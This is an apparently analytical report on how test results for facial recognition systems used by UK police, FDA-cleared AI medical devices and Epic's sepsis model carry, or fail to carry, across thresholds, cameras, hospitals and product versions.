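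That fall is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest. In its test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 lowered TPIR by only 1.6 percentage points. Poor images are one likely reason, because they lower the similarity scores of true matches, pushing more of them below the threshold. Another likely reason is that many of the lost "possible matches" were wrong. The two percentages do not distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show how many real suspects the police lost. To find out, the police could have rerun a sample of old searches with known outcomes at both thresholds.

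Newer figures suggest the lower threshold stayed in use. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectorate counted matches as the chiefs' council did, the police cannot have used the 2024 threshold for most of that year.

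The test findings were also slow to reach ministers, the regulator and the public. The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Ministers first heard of the bias that October, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to the same source. The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

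### An old version and its replacement

The software was already old when the laboratory's results came out. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The two versions use different algorithms, which Cognitec calls B12 and B16, and the company completely replaced the face-finding component between them. A Cognitec manager said the upgrades improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias".

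NIST's results for Cognitec support the claim of improvement. For West African women aged 65 and over, the demographic group with the most errors, the false match rate (FMR) fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one that Cognitec submitted in 2024. The company says the 2024 algorithm falls between B12 and B16 in accuracy and bias. If that is right, citing its NIST result for the Police National Database would have made the police system look better than it was, and citing the laboratory's findings against Cognitec's current product would probably make that product look worse than it is.

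Biometric Update reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without ever updating it. A current NIST ranking of Cognitec would have been almost useless as evidence about a system that old.

The Home Office responded to the findings by reissuing training and guidance and asking the police inspectorate to investigate. It relied heavily on human review, in which a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match before anyone acts on it. There is some evidence that this works. Police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey showed that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

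In November 2026 the inspectorate reported weaknesses in the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on one too heavily and acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a new law on such technology and an independent body to enforce standards.

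The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. The Home Office says it chose the algorithm in an open competition that included tests in its own test environment, and that the National Physical Laboratory then tested the algorithm with methods similar to those it used for Cognitec. These tests are much better evidence than IDEMIA's first place in NIST's August 2026 ranking, because they concern the algorithm that the Home Office selected.

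In December 2025 the Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026 and wrote that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This assurance holds only if the police keep to those settings. In 2024 a threshold that reduced the bias gave them fewer leads, so they abandoned it within about a month.

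## Carrying a result to a different threshold, camera and crowd

A test of the right supplier's software can still mislead a buyer if the settings, cameras or crowds were different. Essex Police took its early threshold from tests of NEC's software, although its own supplier is Corsight. It first relied on American results for Corsight, and later commissioned two tests of the system it uses.

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024. Cameras on marked vans scan a street for about 2,000 people on a watchlist. When the software raises an alert, an operator compares the camera image with the watchlist photo, and officers may then stop the person. According to the force's equality impact assessment, by February 2026 the cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, which led to 120 arrests.

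Public bodies in Britain use such assessments to show that they have considered how a policy affects different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the technology might discriminate.

### The evidence Essex cited

Essex Police's main evidence on bias was NIST's results for Corsight_003, an algorithm Corsight supplied in 2022. At a threshold where the false match rate (FMR) for white men was 0.0010, or 1 in 1,000, it was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The force subtracted the lowest rate from the highest, called the result (0.0006) the "bias differential", and wrote that no algorithm tested at the time had a lower one.

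The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the assessment. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* set out two main charges against it. One was that NIST's website had no data to support either the 0.0006 figure or the claim that Corsight's algorithm was the least biased.

The charge about the figure is probably too strong. NIST (2019) broke down its mugshot results by the same four groups, so Corsight may have taken its rates from a later edition of that report. But the critics were right about the ranking. In July 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the highest FMR for any group with Corsight's algorithm was 20.63 times the geometric mean for all groups, compared with slightly over 6 times for the best algorithm. When Computer Weekly checked NIST's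 table in 2025, Corsight's worst FMR was 113 times its best, which ranked the algorithm 22nd on this measure. The ratio for the top-ranked algorithm, from IDEMIA, was 5.

Corsight looks much better in the four-group comparison partly because the comparison leaves out the people with the most false matches, such as older West African women. Subtracting one small rate from another also makes the difference look negligible, even though Black women's rate was more than twice white women's. Corsight had made a stronger claim in 2022, when it announced that its false match rate for Black subjects was "now identical" to that for white subjects, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Corsight AI facial recognition tech ranks top in NIST bias testing*.

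The second charge, that Essex took the threshold of 0.6 from tests of NEC's software, is correct. The National Physical Laboratory did not publish a test of Corsight's software until March 2026, so the earlier assessment can't have drawn on one. Essex ran every deployment at 0.55 (which it also writes as 55), not 0.6.

A second force has since borrowed the threshold. Kent Police (2026) planned to adopt the Essex system, and its *Equality impact assessment* reused much of the Essex document. The June 2026 version still cites the laboratory's findings for "a threshold setting of 0.6 and above", although it also warns that any threshold is "bespoke to the specific software". Kent also reports only one false alert in Essex, although Essex had recorded four by then.

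Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, went too far when she said that Essex had relied exclusively on tests of other forces' software, because the force had also cited two American tests of Corsight's. The second was a US Department of Homeland Security trial in September 2022, in which Corsight's algorithm correctly identified 99.8% of people, and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out that the trial assessed bias only in correct matches. It therefore provides no evidence about who would suffer false alerts.

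### From one comparison to a whole watchlist

Even if Corsight's NIST figures are accurate, they can't describe street use, because they are rates for single comparisons and the van compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist. If the software makes a separate comparison with each of N faces, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and a watchlist of 2,000 faces, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. At that rate, more than 2.2 million of the faces Essex Police scanned would have set off false alerts. The force recorded only 354 alerts of any kind, so its threshold must be far stricter than the one behind Corsight's figures.

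When false matches are rare, the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert is roughly the number of faces on the list (N) times the false match rate (FMR). The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces, suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. With 2,000 faces on the list, that requires an FMR below one in 2 million. The National Physical Laboratory's results at Essex's threshold imply an FMR of about one in 100 million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the level in Corsight's figures.

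This conversion is approximate, because some algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons. Also, NIST's demographic tables compare people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than a random passer-by and a random face on a watchlist. Neither point comes close to explaining a 100,000-fold difference.

A comparison between groups may not hold at another threshold either. At a strict threshold, only the most similar pairs of faces produce false matches, and some groups may have many more such pairs than others. In Corsight's figures, Black men had a lower FMR than white men. When the laboratory tested a later version, Apollo 4, at a threshold of 45, the order reversed, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1.76% for Black men and 0.23% for white men. The version and the images had changed as well as the threshold, so the cause is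 uncertain.

The laboratory ran its test with about 180,000 faces on the watchlist and calculated the rates for shorter lists:

| Threshold | True positive identification rate (TPIR) | False alerts in test | FPIR, 180,000 faces | Expected FPIR, 18,000 faces | Expected FPIR, 1,800 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
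| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts. A force that made its watchlist ten times as long would therefore have to raise its threshold by about 12 points to keep the number of false alerts the same. It would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

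It is easy to quote a rate from the wrong column. On its website, Essex Police gives the likelihood of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the 180,000-face list and the ratio from the 1,800-face list.

### Two tests of the Essex system

The two tests that Essex commissioned produced very different results at the same threshold. The National Physical Laboratory measured a TPIR of 89%. Researchers at the University of Cambridge measured 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

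The laboratory ran Apollo 4 on stored video, not on footage from Essex's cameras. The video came from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff, and the laboratory had already used it to test NEC's software. In the video, 401 actors and police cadets walk through the crowd about ten times each. The testers had asked them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. The days were bright and sunny. The participants' watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits, taken with a good camera on the same day as the video.

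In February 2025, the Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey tested the system by having 188 actors walk past the force's vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The test included Essex's own cameras, settings and surroundings, so it is better evidence of how many wanted people the force was catching at the time. But it covered one town in one month, and the rate might be higher elsewhere or in better light.

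The two results differ by 39 percentage points, far too much to be chance even with only 188 actors. The length of the watchlist can't explain the difference either, because the laboratory's list was enormous, and a longer list makes a correct match slightly harder, if it has any effect.

Cameras and surroundings are the most likely cause. In the laboratory's own footage, the TPIR varied by nine points between deployments, and those were all in summer. Essex's vans may have had worse angles or light. More actors may have had partly covered faces, a possible factor that the Cambridge researchers examined. The actors may also have looked less like their watchlist photographs on the day.

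The software may have differed too. The laboratory identified the version it tested as Apollo 4, but the force calls the software Cambridge tested only "the Corsight Algorithm". If Corsight updated it between the tests, part of the gap could be a real improvement. The force could separate these causes by running the current version on recordings from Chelmsford, if it still has them. In November 2025 the county's independent Data Ethics Committee advised Essex to bring the two research teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

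### The disagreement over demographic groups

Both teams found that the software was best at recognising Black men. In the Cambridge test, the rate of correct identification was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for white participants, and the researchers called the difference between Black participants and other groups statistically significant. The laboratory measured a TPIR of 90.8% for Black participants and 87.6% for white participants, and judged that the difference could be due to chance.

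The two results are quite compatible, although Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's explanation of its threshold, presents them as disagreeing about whether the disparity is significant. In Cambridge's test about half the actors went unrecognised, so a modest difference in similarity scores could move many people across the threshold. In the laboratory's test most people were already well above it, so the same difference would move fewer. If scores follow a bell curve, the shift that separates recognition rates of 45% and 55% would separate 87.6% from about 92%. The laboratory's figure for Black participants, 90.8%, has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it fits a shift of that size or a much smaller one.

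More Black participants attended on 28 July than on the other days, and that deployment had the highest TPIR. Some of their apparent advantage in the laboratory's comparison may therefore have come from the location or the weather.

A higher TPIR for Black people does not directly affect passers-by who are not on the list, but it means a wanted person is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation" (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

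For false alerts, which do affect innocent people, there is very little evidence at threshold 55. Only three people set off any in the laboratory's test, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but it was very unlikely to find one when so few people set off false alerts. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant, and Black women had the highest rate, as they did in the laboratory's test of Cognitec's software.

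Whether the laboratory called the software "equitable" also depended on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.267% for Black women. This exceeds the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting. With 1,800 faces and the same threshold, the expected rate was 0.027%, and the software passed.

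In its assessment, Essex says that Cambridge found no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, though Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every participant were equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The study therefore did find a disparity, though it is weak evidence of bias in false alerts.

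### Forty-five expected false alerts and four recorded

The laboratory's scaling rule can be used to compare its test with Essex's record. At one false alert per 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800, the 2,586,230 faces in that record should have produced about 45 false alerts, or about 50 with a watchlist of 2,000. The force recorded four, and a count that low would almost never happen by chance if 45 were the right expectation.

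The forecast is shaky because it rests on seven false alerts, and the laboratory's rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them in her ten walks. Without her, the forecast for Essex falls to about 13.

The people were different too. None of the 168 white participants had a false alert at threshold 55, and Essex crowds probably include a larger share of white people than the test did. The laboratory's watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, a mix that is unlikely to match the people Essex is looking for. The force does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so nobody can adjust the forecast properly.

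The number of faces is also uncertain. The laboratory merged repeated sightings of the same person on the same walk, but a van may count the same passer-by several times. Published totals vary widely. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives 383,356 match attempts in 38 deployments up to early 2025, while BBC News' *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* reports about 1.3 million faces in a little over 40 deployments up to February 2025. The force's website gives "more than 108,000" for 76 deployments, while its assessment gives 2.59 million for the same deployments. A total that is three times too high would make the forecast three times too high.

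Poor street images may reduce false alerts as well as correct ones, because a blurred or half-hidden face tends to get a low score against everybody. This would fit Cambridge's low TPIR, and it would mean that a low false alert rate comes partly from the system failing to recognise people in general.

Finally, some of the 350 alerts that Essex counts as correct could be false. Officers do not stop everyone who sets off an alert, and when they don't, an operator decides whether to label the alert "positive" by comparing two pictures.

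The field logs contain even less information about missed people. When a wanted person walks past without an alert, the system records nothing unusual, and the police normally don't know that the person was there. A force can therefore report scanning millions of faces with very few false alerts while missing half the wanted people who walk past. To measure the TPIR, somebody has to send known people past the cameras, as Cambridge did.

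Essex has one partial check from its own operations. After its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, it ran the day's footage again at a threshold of 0.40. Nine people set off alerts, including the five who had done so live. The other four appeared to be people on the watchlist, though the force could not be certain. One of the original five was the false alert, so the live system had apparently caught four people on the watchlist and missed four. The force took the check to suggest that there were "no issues with the software". The sample of eight is tiny and leaves out anyone who scored below 0.40, but the result is close to Cambridge's 50.7%.

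### The pause and the return

The October 2024 false alert came from a thumbnail image on the watchlist. Corsight changed the software to reject such images, and Essex expected this to prevent a repeat. Three more false alerts followed within nine days in August 2025. On 18 August the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte image that it should have rejected. On 23 August a picture of reasonable quality produced a false match that scored 55.19, just over the threshold. On 26 August a side-view picture of a missing child matched somebody else with a score of 75.46.

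A threshold of 63 would not have stopped the last of these alerts. The laboratory saw no false alert above 61, even with a watchlist about 90 times as long as Essex's, but its watchlist consisted of custody photographs, whereas Essex also uses pictures from families. The force's website attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images. The side view was a bad pose, but the file was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended size.

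Essex Police stopped its deployments that day. In its assessment, the force gives the false alerts as the reason, and also lists a pause among its responses to the Cambridge findings. Computer Weekly asked about the pause in March 2026, after an audit by the data protection regulator had made it public. The force mentioned only the potential bias (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*).

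Corsight then changed the system again. The software now analyses a live face only if it is at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, and rejects watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight also adjusted the algorithm to reduce the disparity in correct matches. These changes may well help, but a stricter size limit can also leave more passers-by unchecked. The Cambridge result applies to the system before these changes.

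Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55. Paul Taylor, the police service's chief scientific adviser, told the force that a threshold of 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points, and that the change was "not necessarily worth" it. The false-alarm figure fits only the 180,000-face watchlist. With 1,800 faces, the increase would be about 0.0023 points.

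Taylor's conclusion could still be right, because wanted people are rare in a crowd. If the 350 correct alerts were 89% of the wanted people who passed, the lower threshold would have added about seven more. At the laboratory's rates, it would have added about 60 false alerts. But Essex has had about a tenth of the false alerts those rates predict, so the increase would be about five. If Cambridge's TPIR is more accurate, the lower threshold might catch more than seven extra people. Essex kept the threshold at 55 without a measurement of this trade-off on its updated system.

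Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false matches. At the force's earlier rate, that many faces would produce about half a false alert, so zero would be likely even if the software had not improved. The force's log for one of the 2026 deployments lists an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct match, or someone may have filled in the log wrongly.

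The system now raises an alert for about one face in 2,000, compared with one in 7,300 before the pause. It may be recognising more of the wanted people who pass or counting faces differently, or the vans may be used in places with more wanted people. Repeating the Cambridge test with the new software would help show which explanation is right.

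## Clearing a medical device by comparison with an earlier one

The police forces in the earlier sections relied informally on other systems' test results. In the US, medical devices can officially be cleared for sale by comparison with another product, and nearly all AI medical devices are cleared this way.

### From predicate to clearance

A company first chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market that the FDA will compare with the new one. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate also determines the new device's classification and the special requirements it must meet. The company can ask the FDA in advance whether it agrees with the choice. The predicate doesn't have to be the best device of its kind, so the comparison sets a minimum standard and doesn't rank devices.

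The company must then show that the two devices have the same intended use, which is a broad category. Alerting doctors to urgent scans can be a single intended use even if one device looks for blocked arteries and the other for bleeding. A narrower statement, the indications for use, gives the exact condition, patients and type of scan, and it can differ between the two devices.

If the two devices work differently, the company has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that picks out urgent scans, the company files a description of the algorithm, an analysis of hazards, and the software's results on a set of test scans. It also has to show that the software would get urgent scans reviewed sooner. The test scans can come from hospital archives, because the 510(k) route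 does not require a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients and follow them from then on.

A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can go through a procedure called De Novo, in which the FDA judges it on its own evidence. Later products can use that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

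After a 510(k) clearance, the FDA publishes its decision letter and usually a summary written by the company. A detailed summary compares the device with its predicate and gives the number of test scans and the main accuracy figures. The public does not see the scans or the full submission.

### A chain from strokes to abdominal gas

One chain of AI devices begins in February 2018 with Viz.AI's ContaCT, which checks brain scans for a blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist by phone. It had no predicate, so it went through De Novo. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *ContaCT*, describes a test of version 1.0 on 300 stored scans from two US sites. The FDA blacked out the accuracy goals the software had to meet. In announcing the decision, FDA officials noted that later triage software could now use the 510(k) route.

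Less than six months later, the Israeli firm Aidoc used ContaCT as the predicate for BriefCase, which looks for bleeding in the brain on a different type of CT scan. It alerts a radiologist at a desktop computer instead of a stroke specialist on a phone. Aidoc wrote in its summary, republished in Innolitics' *BriefCase*, that the indications for use "differ slightly".

In June 2020 the brain-bleed software became the predicate for a BriefCase product that looks for free gas in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel. Aidoc's summary, also republished by Innolitics, describes the two products as identical except for the images used to train the algorithm. This difference is large, because the training images determine what such an algorithm can detect.

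In November 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of the abdominal software, with the 2020 version as its predicate (FDA, 2025). Aidoc had obtained another clearance in the meantime, which widened the group of permitted users.

| Decision | Device and what it looks for | Main predicate | New test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2018 | ContaCT: blocked brain artery | None | 300 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
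| Aug 2018 | BriefCase: bleeding in the brain | ContaCT | 198 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| June 2020 | BriefCase: free gas in the abdomen | BriefCase for brain bleeding | 184 | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Dec 2020 | BriefCase: several conditions, more types of user | Earlier BriefCase clearances | None | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | BriefCase-Triage: free gas in the abdomen | June 2020 BriefCase | 394 | 94.2% | 94.6% |

Aidoc added new patient data to the chain each time its software began looking for a different condition, and again when it retrained the abdominal algorithm. It therefore did not sell the abdominal software based on brain scans alone. The software did not inherit its accuracy evidence from its predicate, as critics of 510(k) often suggest products do.

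Other claims did pass down the chain without new data. In December 2020 Aidoc extended BriefCase from radiologists to other "appropriately trained medical specialists". According to the summary, republished by Innolitics, performance data "was not needed to support this modification". This is reasonable for the algorithm, which gives the same output whoever is looking, but a specialist who reads fewer scans may respond to an alert differently. The change is hard to notice in the 2025 summary because its comparison table lists the same users for both versions, although the indications it quotes for the 2020 version mention only trained radiologists.

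The evidence that the software saves time also became less direct. Viz.AI had records of when the radiologist alerted a specialist for 44 correctly flagged scans. The radiologists took 59 minutes on average, and ContaCT took 7. In 2020 Aidoc compared BriefCase's average alert time of 4.4 minutes with the 94 minutes that passed before a radiologist opened the scan. In 2025 it compared the new version (10 seconds) only with the old one (264 seconds). The claim of faster care therefore depends on how long radiologists took in the earlier study. All these comparisons measure when the software sends an alert, not when a doctor acts on it.

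None of these tests measured whether patients did better. For ContaCT, the FDA relied on published research in which each minute saved before stroke treatment gave patients an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. That estimate does not cover patients with free gas in the abdomen.

The tests also cover some hospitals' equipment better than others'. Aidoc's 2020 test used only CT scanners with at least 64 rows of detectors. The 2025 test dropped this limit, but only 6 of its 394 scans came from machines with fewer rows. The summary cautions that performance may vary with other scanner types.

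Aidoc tested the 2025 version and its predicate on different scans, and the 95% confidence interval for the predicate's sensitivity runs from 81.5% to 96.7%, which includes the 2025 version's 94.2%. The table therefore does not establish that the 2025 version is more accurate.

Chains like this are common. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that went through 510(k) in 2024. They had 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had also come through 510(k) and only four through De Novo. Of the 155 devices, 126 relied on a single predicate. Fifty of the predicates did not use AI, so they could not provide evidence about an algorithm's accuracy. Like BriefCase, two other products in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of AI for intensive care, had predicates meant for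 different conditions, body parts and types of image.

### The search for trials behind 1,357 devices

The largest recent count of evidence for such devices is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then checked the trials by hand. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names combined with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

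Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial that mainly measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 enrolled fewer than 500 people.

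Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a trial, compared with 12 of the 126 heart devices and none of the 22 anaesthesiology devices. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 prospective trials.

The count is best read as a minimum, because a company's FDA summary may omit a trial that began after clearance or that a university ran independently. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening that used FDA-cleared software, but their search appears to have missed it, since their table lists no trial from a single country outside the US. They acknowledge that they could not open every summary and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures don't show that AI devices are worse tested than others.

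A device without a registered trial may still have been tested on patient data. Tests on stored scans, like those in the BriefCase chain, usually don't need to be registered as trials. In an earlier study, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) applied a less demanding test, whether a device had any published clinical validation. They found none for 226 of the 521 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022, as MedTech Dive reported. The two studies counted different things, so the rise in the share without evidence, from 43% in that study to 97.5% in the newer one, does not show that evidence has declined.

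Both studies also depend on the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the list can miss products whose filings don't mention AI prominently.

### Recalls soon after clearance

If thin evidence lets faulty devices through, some of them should later be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices.

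The 43% is a share of recalls, and the share of devices is much smaller. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices went a full year without a recall. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate event. Recalled devices had three events on average, and a single fault could account for several of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors made up 109 of the events. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm is unlikely to have caused.

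Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices, after adjustment for company type, specialty and period of clearance. This fits the idea that testing catches faults early, but the study cannot prove it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls, possibly because their products are more widely used and more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use.

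A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but the article gives no other figures. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 FDA-authorised devices and also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. Many of these devices were probably in the earlier study too, so the result is only partly independent of it.

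### The case for clearance

To clear a device, the FDA judges whether it does a stated job safely, and many of these jobs are modest. With ContaCT, radiologists still read every scan. The FDA reasoned that if the software misses a blocked artery, the patient gets the same care as without it, while a false alert takes up a little of a specialist's time. On that reasoning, a good accuracy test is enough to let such a product onto the market, provided that doctors don't become less careful when no alert appears.

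Some devices need even less evidence. In comments reposted by Awesome Capital (2024), Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, noted that more than half of the 226 devices without published validation were radiology products. Most of these help to store and send images, and Shah doubted that they need prospective studies. Shah added that the technology a device resembles "would have had clinical validation the first time it got approved". This argument is weaker for AI that makes findings itself. The first test in the BriefCase chain was about blocked arteries, so Aidoc needed new scans for everything else.

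Companies may also hold unpublished data. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept this and add that the FDA has non-public monitoring systems. Unpublished data can justify the FDA's decision, but a hospital can't use them to choose between products.

The strongest practical objection to requiring outcome trials is that they are slow. The November 2025 BriefCase clearance took 38 days, according to Innolitics. A trial of patient outcomes can take years, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the version under test may be obsolete by the end. They propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, which would not delay a product's launch. Even 2,000 may be too few. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%, but it would need about 13,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 9%. Running trials this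 large for every version of every triage tool is impractical. It makes more sense to run them for a type of product that many hospitals use, and to test each new version for accuracy.

### Claims that go beyond clearance

"FDA-cleared" means that the FDA found a device substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate, so the company may sell it in the US for its stated use. The FDA's letter to Aidoc refers to a rule on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars companies from presenting clearance as official approval of a device.

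Clearance also does not show that a device is as good as its current rivals. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI that analyses heart scans, concludes that clearance does not establish that competing products give comparable results or that patients benefit. The required accuracy can also be low. Aidoc's summaries give a goal of 80% for its 2025 test, which a device that misses almost one positive scan in five can meet if the test is large enough.

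A clearance for one use does not cover everything sold under the same name. In January 2026, the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase-Triage that flags brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) of 3 mm or more, after a test on 544 stored scans (FDA, 2026). The predicate, meaning the earlier device it was compared with, was a BriefCase version cleared only for aneurysms above 5 mm. A hospital still running that version can't cite the new clearance as evidence that its software finds the smaller ones. Companies can also make some changes without a new clearance, so even the right clearance may describe an older version than the one in use.

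*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their 510(k) summaries. The two did not match for 15 devices, and some companies advertised AI features that their clearance did not cover.

Doctors can make the same mistake when they use a device. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warned that some health care providers may not know what stroke-alert software is for. The software cannot rule out a blocked artery, and some products don't check every artery in the brain. A doctor who treats the absence of an alert as a negative diagnosis is using the device in a way the FDA hasn't cleared, and in that case the FDA's argument that a missed case does no harm no longer holds. The agency also cautioned that performance in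 clinical practice may not match the results companies submit before clearance.

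## Carrying medical accuracy figures to other products and hospitals

A hospital that buys medical AI usually relies on an accuracy figure measured elsewhere. Researchers have checked whether such figures hold when the hospital, version, product or equipment changes. One of the most heavily tested products is a program that warns of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs.

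### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to repeatedly score each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

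Researchers at the University of Michigan then ran an external validation, a test on data from a place that took no part in building the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while flagging a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18%. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

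Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question. A hospital that wants early warning needs to know how accurate the scores are before a clinician acts.

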